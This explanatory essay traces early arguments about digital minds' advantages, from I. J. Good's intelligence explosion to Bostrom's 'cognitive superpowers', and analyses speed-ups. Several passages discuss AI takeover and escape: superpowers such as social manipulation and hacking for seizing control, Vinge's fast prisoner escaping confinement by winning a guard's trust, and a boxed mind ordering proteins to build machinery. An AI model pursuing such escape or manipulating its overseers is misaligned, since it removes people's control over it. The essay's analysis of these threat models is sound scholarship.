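# Early lists of the advantages of digital minds, and how the cognitive superpowers list rearranged them

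## What were the advantage lists, and what is the superpowers list?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. In the early 1960s the British statistician I. J. Good began to set down reasons why such a mind might do better than a human mind, and over the next fifty years a few other writers added to them. Some of the reasons concern hardware, such as the fact that electronic parts switch far faster than nerve cells fire. Others concern software, which is easy to duplicate and might be able to rewrite itself. By 2012 researchers were gathering these reasons into lists of advantages. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom added a different kind of list, made up of six kinds of work at which a machine might excel. He called them cognitive superpowers.

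Being easy to copy is a property of a machine, while out-planning opponents is a task a machine might do well. A machine sitting idle in a locked room can still be easy to copy, which an engineer can check by copying its files and starting up the duplicate. Out-planning requires opponents, and its difficulty depends on who they are. Being easy to copy also doesn't guarantee that a machine does a task well, since a thousand copies of a weak chess player need not add up to a strong one.

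### Digital minds, superintelligence and takeoff

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) described two types of digital mind. An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a software copy of the workings of a particular person's brain. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an engineered system that can do the range of intellectual work that humans do.

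Nobody has uploaded a human being, but Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) described how it might be done. Researchers would learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. They would then take one brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the unit models were good enough, the computer would respond to inputs much as that brain would have. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program.

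AGIs and uploads are both software, so both are easy to copy, but they do not share every advantage equally. Engineers can build an AGI so that its parts are easy to understand and modify, whereas the makers of an upload may have copied a brain they do not understand. Sotala pointed out that an AGI might even read its own design documents. An AGI might also need much less computing power, because its designers can use any algorithm that works, while an upload has to reproduce everything relevant that a brain does.

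Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea is much older than Bostrom's book. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "the Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought existing models of the future would fail.

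Takeoff, a more neutral word, means the passage from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability, however long that takes. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains advantages and influence so quickly that it becomes the dominant power before people can properly react. Sotala took that possibility seriously, but he also thought that arguments over whether it was plausible distracted people from the danger that digital minds developing over years or decades could become just as dominant.

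### Properties and tasks

Sotala defined an advantage as any factor that may lead digital minds to accumulate more optimization power than humans have. Optimization power is an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, and intelligence, allies and resources all contribute to it. The definition doesn't specify the goals, so thinking faster counts as an advantage whether a mind wants to prove theorems or rob a bank.

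Bostrom picked his six tasks with one goal in view. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on the book, presents them as the abilities that might matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, or making itself more intelligent;
- strategizing, or reaching distant goals against opposition;
- social manipulation, or winning people's support and steering what they do;
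- hacking, or stealing hardware, money and infrastructure through computer systems;
- technology research, or inventing the means of military force, surveillance and space transport;
- economic productivity, or making money to spend on the rest.

According to the reading group, Bostrom counts an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A mind that ran 10% faster than a human brain would have an advantage in Sotala's sense but fall far short of a superpower in Bostrom's. Because the measure is relative, a machine could also lose a superpower without changing, because its rivals had improved.

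One property can help with many tasks. Easily made copies of a digital mind could staff a research laboratory, a trading firm or a propaganda campaign. Success at a task can also provide what a property needs to be useful. Copies are useless without computers to run them on, and in the copying section of his survey, Sotala mentioned hacking as one way for a digital mind to get those computers. Bostrom made hacking a separate entry in his list of superpowers.

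The distinction between the two kinds of list is not perfectly sharp. Sotala's advantages include superior communication and the improvement of algorithms, which are both things a mind does. Self-improvement in particular looks a lot like intelligence amplification, one of the superpowers. But the two kinds of claim require different evidence. We can establish that a program has access to its own source code by examining the program, but to establish that it improves AI systems better than all the world's engineers together, we also need to know what the engineers can do.

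### The texts and their purposes

Good wanted someone to build an ultraintelligent machine, and his 1965 paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on its early construction. Most of the paper is a theory of how groups of neurons might embody and recall meanings, which he hoped would help designers. Near the start, he discusses what such a machine might do better than a person, because he expected it to be enormously expensive and so had to ask what it would be worth. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), is closer to a forecast and includes a date, 1978, which he offered as a guess. It appeared in *The Scientist Speculates: An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas*, a collection he edited.

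Eliezer Yudkowsky also had designers in mind. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) analyses intelligence at five levels, from code up to deliberation, and only its third part covers the advantages that minds in general could have over evolved minds. Yudkowsky treated these advantages partly as a guide to engineering. Evolution has no foresight, and it tuned human thought to run on slow neurons, so a designer has reason to depart from the human pattern, but Yudkowsky warned against discarding parts whose function nobody yet understood. His notice about the draft, *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, lists "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and improve its own design, as one subject of the third part.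 The version printed in 2007 keeps the three-part structure.

Hanson supposed that writing an AGI from scratch would prove extremely hard and that uploads would therefore come first, and he tried to forecast what would then happen to wages, population and human values. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also made a forecast, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But he was also giving a warning. He asked whether people could guide events so as to survive them, argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined in practice, and named human extinction as one possible result.

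The same beliefs about machines could support opposite advice. In *Sites*, a mailing-list post of November 1996, Yudkowsky announced a web essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, which he had written to stress how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The essay's provisional meaning of life was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Some years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The expectation that machines would surpass people had not changed, but the view of how that was likely to turn out had.

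Most of the later texts are closer to the warning than to the invitation. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter was about AI as a factor in global risk. Sotala wrote that the crucial danger lay in minds with more optimization power than humanity and goals very different from humanity's. Carl Shulman's 2010 paper dealt more narrowly with uploads and how the ability to copy, delete and restore them might improve their coordination. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published a second survey in the same year as Sotala's, and Bostrom's book followed in 2014.

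| Year | Text | Main purpose | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Good, essay on social implications | Forecast | Short essay |
| 1965 | Good, paper on the ultraintelligent machine | Design | Long paper, mostly on brains and meaning |
| 1993 | Vinge | Forecast and warning | Essay |
| 1994 | Hanson | Forecast | Economic scenario |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky, *Staring Into The Singularity* | Persuasion | Web essay |
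| 2002 | Yudkowsky, paper on levels of organization | Design | Theory of intelligence, with advantages in the last part |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky, chapter on global risk | Warning | Book chapter |
| 2010 | Shulman | Forecast | Paper on uploads |
| 2012 | Sotala | Assessment of risk | Formal list in four categories |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Forecast and warning | Survey with a formal list |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Warning | Book with a list of advantages and a list of superpowers |

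### How much of the inventory is a reconstruction

Most of these writers argued in prose, and only some of them drew up a formal list. One bulleted list in Vinge's essay gives four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, very close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain. Others contain research projects, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Readers have to pick out Vinge's view of what a machine would do better from the paragraphs in between. So any inventory of "the early advantages" depends partly on how a later reader decides what to count and what to call it.

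In a 1962 essay, Good remarked that machines could communicate with one another so as to act as a single machine, and that human committees are slower because they have to rely on speech. He added that if the communication were tight enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Good was not compiling a list, so he did not classify the remark. In Sotala's survey, it could fit under superior communication or perfect co-operation, which Sotala treated as separate advantages, or under the merging of minds, which he discussed in passing.

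Hanson instead asked what cheap copying would do to an economy. He answered in part that wages would fall to about the lowest level at which some upload would agree to have copies made, which is hardly an advantage for the copies earning those wages. Sotala used the same argument to show that copies might together control a great deal of wealth if they cooperated. He thought copying might be a disadvantage for uploads who cooperated no better than people do.

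The repetition of a reason across these texts is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the writers read one another. Vinge quoted Good's definition and his argument for an intelligence explosion at length. Yudkowsky recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that a sentence in a book by Vinge had settled what he would do with the rest of his life, and that he published *Staring Into The Singularity* a few months later. Sotala cited Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Shulman. Several writers may have listed speed or copying because they found the argument sound, but they did not arrive at it independently.

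## What advantages did I. J. Good see in thinking machines?

Good had worked with the mathematician Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, and Turing also expected machines to overtake people. In about 1951 Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a radio discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes both remarks. Turing's reasons were that the machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

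Other British computing pioneers were more cautious. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes a radio series in which Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, insisted that a computer carries out its instructions blindly, even when some of them change others. Max Newman, a mathematician at Manchester, had reservations about this because a program of moderate length could set off operations too complex for its author to predict. Turing, speaking a week after Newman, argued that people can give a machine orders without knowing the results, and that getting a machine to think would be a lot like teaching. Good's case needs something like Turing's view, because a computer that could do only what its programmer already knew how to do could never design a machine that the programmer couldn't.

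### The first "explosion", 1959

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had devised the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that he hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without precise programming. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) asked how closely the designers of such machines should imitate the brain. The report was based on a lecture Good had given at IBM the previous December.

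Good thought that within ten years electronic units might run a million times as fast as neurons and work more reliably, and that very small, cheap ones would exist. Designers also had an advantage over evolution, which he called wasteful and blind, because people could control artificial selection intelligently. But the brain probably had one advantage over existing computers, since a great deal of it works at once.

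Good also described how a machine might improve its ability to learn. He defined learning as changing a procedure based on experience so that it tends to improve. The method for making those changes is also a procedure, which he called a procedure of type II. A machine could improve that procedure too, then the method it used to improve it, and so on. If a machine could detect that it had found a better way of classifying its experiences, it could reward itself and improve without a trainer.

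On the last page of the text, Good turned from machines that learn to machines that design other machines. Once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

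He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years (20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half). This assumed success within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Open Philanthropy (2016) read him as apparently also predicting an intelligence explosion within the next few decades. That seems fair, because he expected the explosion to follow soon after such a machine. He suspected that a mechanical brain would not be much use until it was near a "critical size", a term also used for the amount of uranium needed to sustain a chain reaction. There would then be only a short period between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

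Historians disagree about where the explosion argument starts. *AI Risk & Opportunity* dates it to this report, while *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI safety, credits the 1965 paper. When Good uses the phrase "intelligence explosion" in that paper, he cites the 1959 report, the 1962 essay and an even earlier source, his 1951 review of a book by Hartree.

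### Newton, the lizard and the United Nations, 1962

In his 1962 essay, Good described a route to the explosion. He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million or so of those years were in human form. He concluded that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but going on to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

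Newton could not have designed a better version of his own brain, because he had no plan of it and no means of getting a bigger one. A machine that knows how it is built can base its successor on its own working design and leave out any faults it finds. Good did not state this advantage explicitly, but later writers on self-improvement emphasized it.

Good expected medicine and information retrieval to advance enormously every month, and a note defines "explosive" development as far faster than any science had ever developed. He also expected the elimination of disease to cause overpopulation and efficient robots to put people out of work, so the machines would have to suggest political and economic remedies for problems their existence had created.

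Good uses the million-fold speed figure again in this essay, as a reason to think his cost estimate might be too high. He had based the estimate on the ten billion or so neurons in the human cortex, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. But a future electronic component would work about a million times as fast as a neuron, so one component could do in turn the work that many neurons do at the same time.

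In this essay, Good also compared closely linked machines with committees that have to rely on speech. Only one member of a committee can usefully talk at a time, and each listener has to work out what the speaker meant. Good supposed that linked machines would form some kind of hierarchy, but he saw no need to specify the details, because the machines would suggest the method themselves. He imagined the robots' "brains" inside the main machines, which would be in continual contact with the robots' bodies.

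Good worried that the machines might come into conflict despite their fast communication, so he thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations. Yet he was optimistic even about machines built by rival powers. If America and Russia built the first two, he wrote, the machines could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government.

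He gave no reason why machines built for rival governments should want to merge, and the governments would have had good reason to stop them. A good connection lets two machines with the same goals act together quickly, but it may only help machines with different goals discover the difference sooner. Later writers suggested that shared goals would be better guaranteed if the cooperating minds were copies of one another.

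### The argument of 1965

The 1965 paper gives the explosion argument in two sentences, which leave some of the steps out. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine is a better designer than any person.
3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. A better designer could therefore design a better machine than that one.
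4. The better machine is also a better designer, so it can improve on its own design, and its successors can do the same.
5. Machine intelligence therefore rises in an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good left the third step unstated, but without it the argument shows only that the machine would beat people at design, which it might do by producing the same designs more cheaply. The fourth step also requires the assumption that a machine that is better overall is better at designing machines.

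The machine also has to be willing to design a better one. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that even an egotistical machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. He had made the same point in 1962, when he suggested that a selfish machine might be allowed to grow larger.

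Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. This is an odd safeguard, because people would rely on the machine for advice about controlling it, and if it were not docile they would have trouble noticing bad advice. In 1959 he had wanted people to give the machines the right aim. When he repeated the "last invention" claim in the conclusions of the 1965 paper, he left out the condition about docility.

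### Why speed might not be enough

By 1965 Good was less confident that fast components could make up for having fewer of them. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, which would give them a speed advantage of about a million times over the brain. But he estimated that the human cortex had about five billion neurons working in parallel, each with thousands of synapses. An electronic part that did the work of a million neurons by handling them in turn would still fall short of the cortex by a factor of 5,000, even without counting the synapses. So he thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at the same time.

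Good imagined building the machine as an artificial neural network whose units were linked by tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two units would be connected if their frequencies were close, and the accuracy of the tuning would set the strength of the connection. An ordinary computer would be available for the kinds of reasoning people already knew how to formalise.

Good then questioned his own sum. Neurons are unreliable, and some die during a person's lifetime, yet the brain works very well, so he inferred that it must have a lot of redundancy, with many neurons sharing work that fewer reliable parts could do. A computer might therefore need far fewer operations than a brain performs. If 5,000 neurons did the work of one reliable component, for instance, the gap in the sum would disappear. He thought it "just possible" that ultraparallel working would not be essential.

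Good still favored a parallel machine, for two reasons. First, it seemed to him a great waste to build a machine in which only a few parts were active at any moment. Second, he was impressed by how quickly people remember things. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. Existing machines could already store that many, but a person can recall the relevant one almost at once. He guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could compete with that. In the paper's conclusions, he says without qualification that the first ultraintelligent machine will need to be ultraparallel.

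Today's large AI systems don't use the radios Good suggested, but they are artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips. Their success shows that his preferred approach was workable, but not that it was the only one that could have worked.

### Bowden's objection and the price of genius

In August 1962 the physicist B. V. Bowden argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to produce human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine capable only of ordinary intellectual work would be uneconomical, but he thought Bowden had overlooked what would come next. If people could build such a machine, it seemed "fairly probable" to Good that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

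Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist J. M. Keynes, who by one estimate had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, because it might save the human race or make it redundant. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes on it.

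Good's reply to Bowden depends heavily on his guess about doubling the cost, for which he offered no calculation. His 1962 remark about the baby Newton gives the guess some support, since people of very different ability have brains built on much the same plan. But an ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass any man, including Newton, and we can't infer from the differences between people what a machine with twice as many parts could do. Bowden's objection can also be met without the guess, because a machine only as good as a person might still be worth building if people could run it faster or copy it cheaply.

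### Does each improvement sustain the next?

Suppose an ultraintelligent machine exists and designs machines better than anyone alive. Good's argument implies that it can design a machine better than itself, but leaves open how much better. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, and each later gain is half the previous one (5% of the first machine's ability, then 2.5%, and so on). The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than 20% better than the first.

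Slower redesigns can cause the same problem. Suppose every machine is 10% better than its maker, but each redesign takes twice as long as the last because the easy improvements are gone. If the first redesign takes a year, the first eight take 255 years and produce machines only a little more than twice as good as the original. Steady exponential growth requires the percentage gain per year to stay constant as the designs get harder, and faster growth requires it to rise. Good's premises imply only that each gain is greater than zero, which is much less than he needed to claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion.

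Good's conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind does not require endless growth. It would hold even if the machines improved a hundredfold and then stopped. It does depend on how high the limit is, and Good had considered limits in 1962. He admitted that machines might be extremely useful for retrieving information and able to write music and poetry at great speed, but that most of what they wrote might seem uninspired next to the work of gifted people. In that case, he thought, specially bred men and women would be the best hope for an explosion in science. He considered it "odds on" that machines had no such limit, and added that if they did, the specially bred geniuses might find a way past it.

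In a note to the same essay, Good considers a more specific worry. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into "insuperable problems of organisation", as businesses and countries do when they grow too large, and this could explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. Good preferred other explanations. A human head can't get much bigger without making its owner top-heavy, and a neuron may already be as small as it can be before noise drowns out its signals. These limits come from having a body, so they would not apply to a machine. This removes only one reason for expecting a low limit, and a very large machine could still be hard to organise. In another note, Good passes on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with small artificial networks may be very misleading about large ones.

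One of the anthology's editors objected, in brackets at the end of the essay, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the point also applies to machine design. Even a very clever designer who needs a new factory or a long series of tests has to wait for them.

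The definition also has a gap. Good measured the machine against "any man however clever", but nobody designs a modern computer alone. A machine that outdid every individual engineer might still add only a little to what thousands of them achieve together. The guess about doubling the cost would help here if it were true, because a modest amount of extra hardware would then produce much more intelligence, at least near the human level. That guess is the closest these texts come to a claim about the size of the gains.

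### What Good hardly developed

Good had already mentioned many of the advantages in the later lists, including fast and reliable components, large memories, hardware that can grow, close communication between machines, and a machine's ability to redesign itself. He saw parallel working, however, as a strength of the brain that machines would have to match. Later writers saw it as an ability that a digital mind could extend by adding more hardware.

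Good barely discussed the advantage of copying. In 1959 he remarked that if designers wired their automata pseudo-randomly, using a repeatable rule that only looks random, all the automata would have identical initial states. But a machine in its initial state has learned nothing, and Good expected people to bring it up like a child, with demonstrations, rewards and punishments, and later with conversation. If they could copy the machine after this education, they would have to educate only one. Good came close to this idea in the same report when he mentioned a "great many exceedingly good" machines, but he did not explain where they would all come from.

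The machine Good had in mind may help explain this. In his 1965 design, much of what the machine had learned would be stored in the tuning of its receivers, so duplicating it would have meant building a second enormous machine and matching the settings one by one. He also worried about the price of a single machine, and he hoped, for the sake of peace, that there would eventually be only one.

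## What does a machine gain by thinking faster?

Good's estimate of a million-fold advantage over neurons was for single components, and a machine built from them might still think slowly. Vinge thought a slow machine of human-level ability was farfetched. He expected programmers to make many false starts while hardware kept improving. By the time somebody wrote a program that could think like a person, computers would be substantially more powerful than a brain, and the spare power could run the program faster.

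### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge introduced fast thinking to argue against confining superhuman machines. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology, had suggested that people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in at home, with only limited data access to masters who thought a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of your own time, you would come up with a way to escape. He called a mind with human abilities but much greater speed "weakly superhuman".

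In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky calculated that a mind sped up a million-fold would experience a year in about 31 seconds. At that speed, Vinge's prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape in a little over five minutes, and a thousand years would take less than nine hours.

The same difference in speed also creates a problem for the prisoner that Vinge didn't mention. A guard who took ten seconds to answer a question would keep the prisoner waiting for almost four months. If escape depended on winning the guard's trust, the prisoner would have a vast amount of time to think but very little information to work with.

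Vinge thought that too much speculation about superintelligence was based on speed. He used "strong superhumanity" to mean something more than a mind like ours running faster. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, then asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be, but he returned to the subject in the last part of the essay.

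Vinge gave communication a central place in his account of strongly superhuman minds. Such minds could exchange information at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Two engineers designing a bridge, for instance, might join into one mind for an afternoon and then separate. Vinge wondered whether the rate of communication between minds might even provide a rule for telling oneself from others. Speeding up a human mind would give it none of these abilities, because it would still be a single mind that had to put its thoughts into words.

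Vinge also doubted that a mind of fixed capacity could make good use of unlimited time. In a passage on immortality, he wrote that after a few thousand years such a mind would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a million-fold speed-up, three thousand subjective years pass in about 26 hours of outside time. He guessed that the weakly superhuman prisoner would last longer, burning out in a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of subjective years.

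In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave an example about people similar to the one about the dog. Some people try to understand linear algebra and never manage it. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could use a long enough paper tape to simulate, one step at a time, a machine that was simulating the mathematician John von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann could do linear algebra, but the person would be no closer to understanding it.

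Both examples are good evidence that extra time doesn't supply every ability a mind lacks, but much weaker evidence that a fast human mind would achieve little. People, unlike dogs, build on the discoveries of earlier generations. Yudkowsky asked what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh, when nobody had imagined much of today's technology. He allowed for a little genetic change, but thought time was the far more obvious answer. If human beings got from eleventh-century technology to jet planes in a thousand years, a weakly superhuman civilisation might advance a long way without becoming strongly superhuman.

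### Steps that must happen in order

A thousand people working for a year put in as many hours as one person working for a thousand years, but they can't always do the same things. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor without already knowing about electricity. Yudkowsky used the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events that can happen one after another, and argued that time as an economic resource amounts to this depth.

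Yudkowsky offered the chipmaker Intel as evidence that people can't easily replace this resource with more staff. Intel could have afforded to hire twice as many researchers, though not easily, but it hadn't done so to bring out new chips twice as fast. He inferred that the company expected its largest future gains to come from discoveries that depended on current ones. The inference isn't conclusive, because Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere, as Carl Shulman pointed out to him.

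Brains are very limited in serial depth. A neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in a second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at each step. Yudkowsky compared this with a computer processor of 2013, which could carry out about 10<sup>14</sup> events in sequence in a day. By comparison, a conversation that had run without a break for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would contain only about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks.

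The comparison overstates the computer's advantage, as Yudkowsky partly conceded, because multiplying two numbers is a very simple operation, while a spoken remark may draw on billions of operations in the speaker's brain. If a digital mind needed 10<sup>12</sup> processor steps in a row to produce one thought, it would have only about a hundred thoughts a day. The processor's speed therefore limits how fast a digital mind could think, but its actual speed depends on how much of each thought the program can work out in parallel.

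### The speed explosion

A fast mind might also design faster computers and then run on them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the result a "speed explosion" and quoted a short version of the argument from Yudkowsky's 1996 web essay. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and machines as capable as people take over that work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year, the two after that in six months, and so on.

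The total, S, is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … years. The terms after the first are the whole series halved, so S = 2 + S/2. This gives S = 4, which means infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

This depends on the machines being able to use each new design the moment they finish it. Suppose instead that every generation of hardware takes three months to manufacture, however fast the designers think:

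| Doublings completed | Time to design the latest | Total time, design only | Total time with manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2.25 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 years | 4.75 years |
| 10 | 34 hours | just under 4 years | about 6.5 years |
| 20 | 2 minutes | just under 4 years | about 9 years |

From the fifth doubling on, manufacture takes longer than design. The total time no longer approaches a limit, because every doubling adds at least three months. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, since twenty doublings, which multiply speed by about a million, now take nine years instead of four. Anyone worried about the prisoner in Vinge's example would welcome the five extra years but not find them very reassuring.

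Harder redesigns limit the speedup more, and they could also slow Good's intelligence explosion. If each doubling of speed takes twice as many subjective years as the one before, every doubling takes two calendar years, even without counting the time needed for manufacture. Speed then grows only exponentially, as it did under human engineers.

Chalmers traced the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the mathematics in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, works differently. His machines do not think any faster as time goes on. They become more numerous, because computing gets cheaper. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, with machines included, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers:

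- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*, so cheaper computing adds researchers faster;
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, so more researchers make computing cheaper faster.

Solomonoff set *A* at about 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays at its original size. Together the two equations give d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. The rate of growth rises with the square of the community's size, rather than in proportion to it as in exponential growth, so *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. If each year's spending would buy, at starting prices, machines equal to a tenth of the original community, this takes about 11 years.

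Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, noting that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He named the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. He still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. For that to happen, doubling the number of researchers has to double the rate at which computing gets cheaper, which Yudkowsky doubted when he considered Intel. If much of the work has to happen in order, a large group of machine researchers will spend much of its time waiting for earlier results.

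Chalmers pointed out that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but he found it unlikely that human thought was anywhere near the physical limits. He also held that a mind that only gets faster does not get more intelligent, and that in principle either speed or intelligence could explode without the other. In his example combining the two, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, which would take the machines beyond both of Vinge's categories within the same four years.

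Yudkowsky later gave up the argument from ever-faster chips. He recalled asking, at seventeen, what would happen to the doubling of computing speeds once computers were doing the research. By 2013 he no longer thought the doubling would matter much, because new chip factories had hardly raised serial speeds since 2004 and a machine could improve faster by rewriting its algorithms or spreading onto existing computers than by waiting for a new factory. He still expected very fast thinking to arrive eventually, because processors were already so much faster than neurons.

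### When thinking is not the slow part

Yudkowsky considered two objections to the value of speed. One was that the first advanced AI might think slowly even if it already used a large share of the world's computing power. He couldn't rule this out, though he noted that a machine with poor algorithms and a lot of hardware would gain more from better algorithms. The other was that fast thinking might be useless without fast senses and fast hands.

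This second objection is more serious in some fields than in others. High-energy physicists have to wait for particle accelerators, and Yudkowsky guessed that thinking twice as fast would help astronomers little because they would still have to wait for telescope time. He put theoretical mathematics at the opposite extreme, since almost nothing but the speed of human thought held people back there in 2013. He believed that most research was closer to mathematics than to astronomy, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the scarce resource, somebody would keep it running while the researchers slept, as astronomers do with telescopes.

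The closed laboratories show what is scarce now, but not what would be scarce if researchers thought a thousand times faster, since they might then use up the equipment time that now goes unused at night. Yudkowsky argued that people have had little reason to build faster instruments while their own brains were the slow part, and that a fast mind would have strong reason to invest in them. But he accepted that building instruments takes longer than rewriting programs, so slow equipment could hold a fast mind back for a while.

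How long slow tools would hold back a fast mind depends partly on how much it can learn by thinking about existing data. Yudkowsky suggested picturing a whole civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, which would put all its effort into getting faster tools. If it could predict the structures of proteins by thought alone, he argued, it might order custom-made proteins from laboratories by email and soon have molecular machinery. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of most known proteins, and no such machinery has followed. This is only weak evidence against him, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and not a fast civilisation. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, so even its predictions did not come from thought alone.

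### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made an argument about processors that puts numbers on this kind of waiting. Suppose a program can divide a fraction *f* of its work among *n* processors, while the rest has to run in order on one. The speed-up for the whole job is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If *f* = 0.9 and a job takes ten hours on one processor, nine of those hours can be divided among more processors. Ten processors cut the nine hours to 54 minutes, so the whole job takes 1 hour 54 minutes, a speed-up of about 5.3. The speed-up is about 9.2 with a hundred processors and about 9.9 with a thousand. It can't exceed 10, because the remaining hour of work can't be divided.

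This is a reason for a digital mind to value serial speed, since faster steps would also shorten the hour of work that extra processors can't shorten. But the same formula applies to any job in which only one part gets faster, with *n* now the speed-up of that part. Suppose a research project takes a person nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a million times as fast would finish in just over a month, which makes the whole project only about 10 times as fast.

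John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people usually use bigger computers to run bigger jobs in the same time, rather than the same jobs in less time. A weather forecaster with a hundred processors might divide the map into finer squares and still wait an hour for the answer. If the processors spend nine-tenths of that hour on the divisible work, one processor would need 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 hours to produce the same forecast. Measured this way, the speed-up is about 90.

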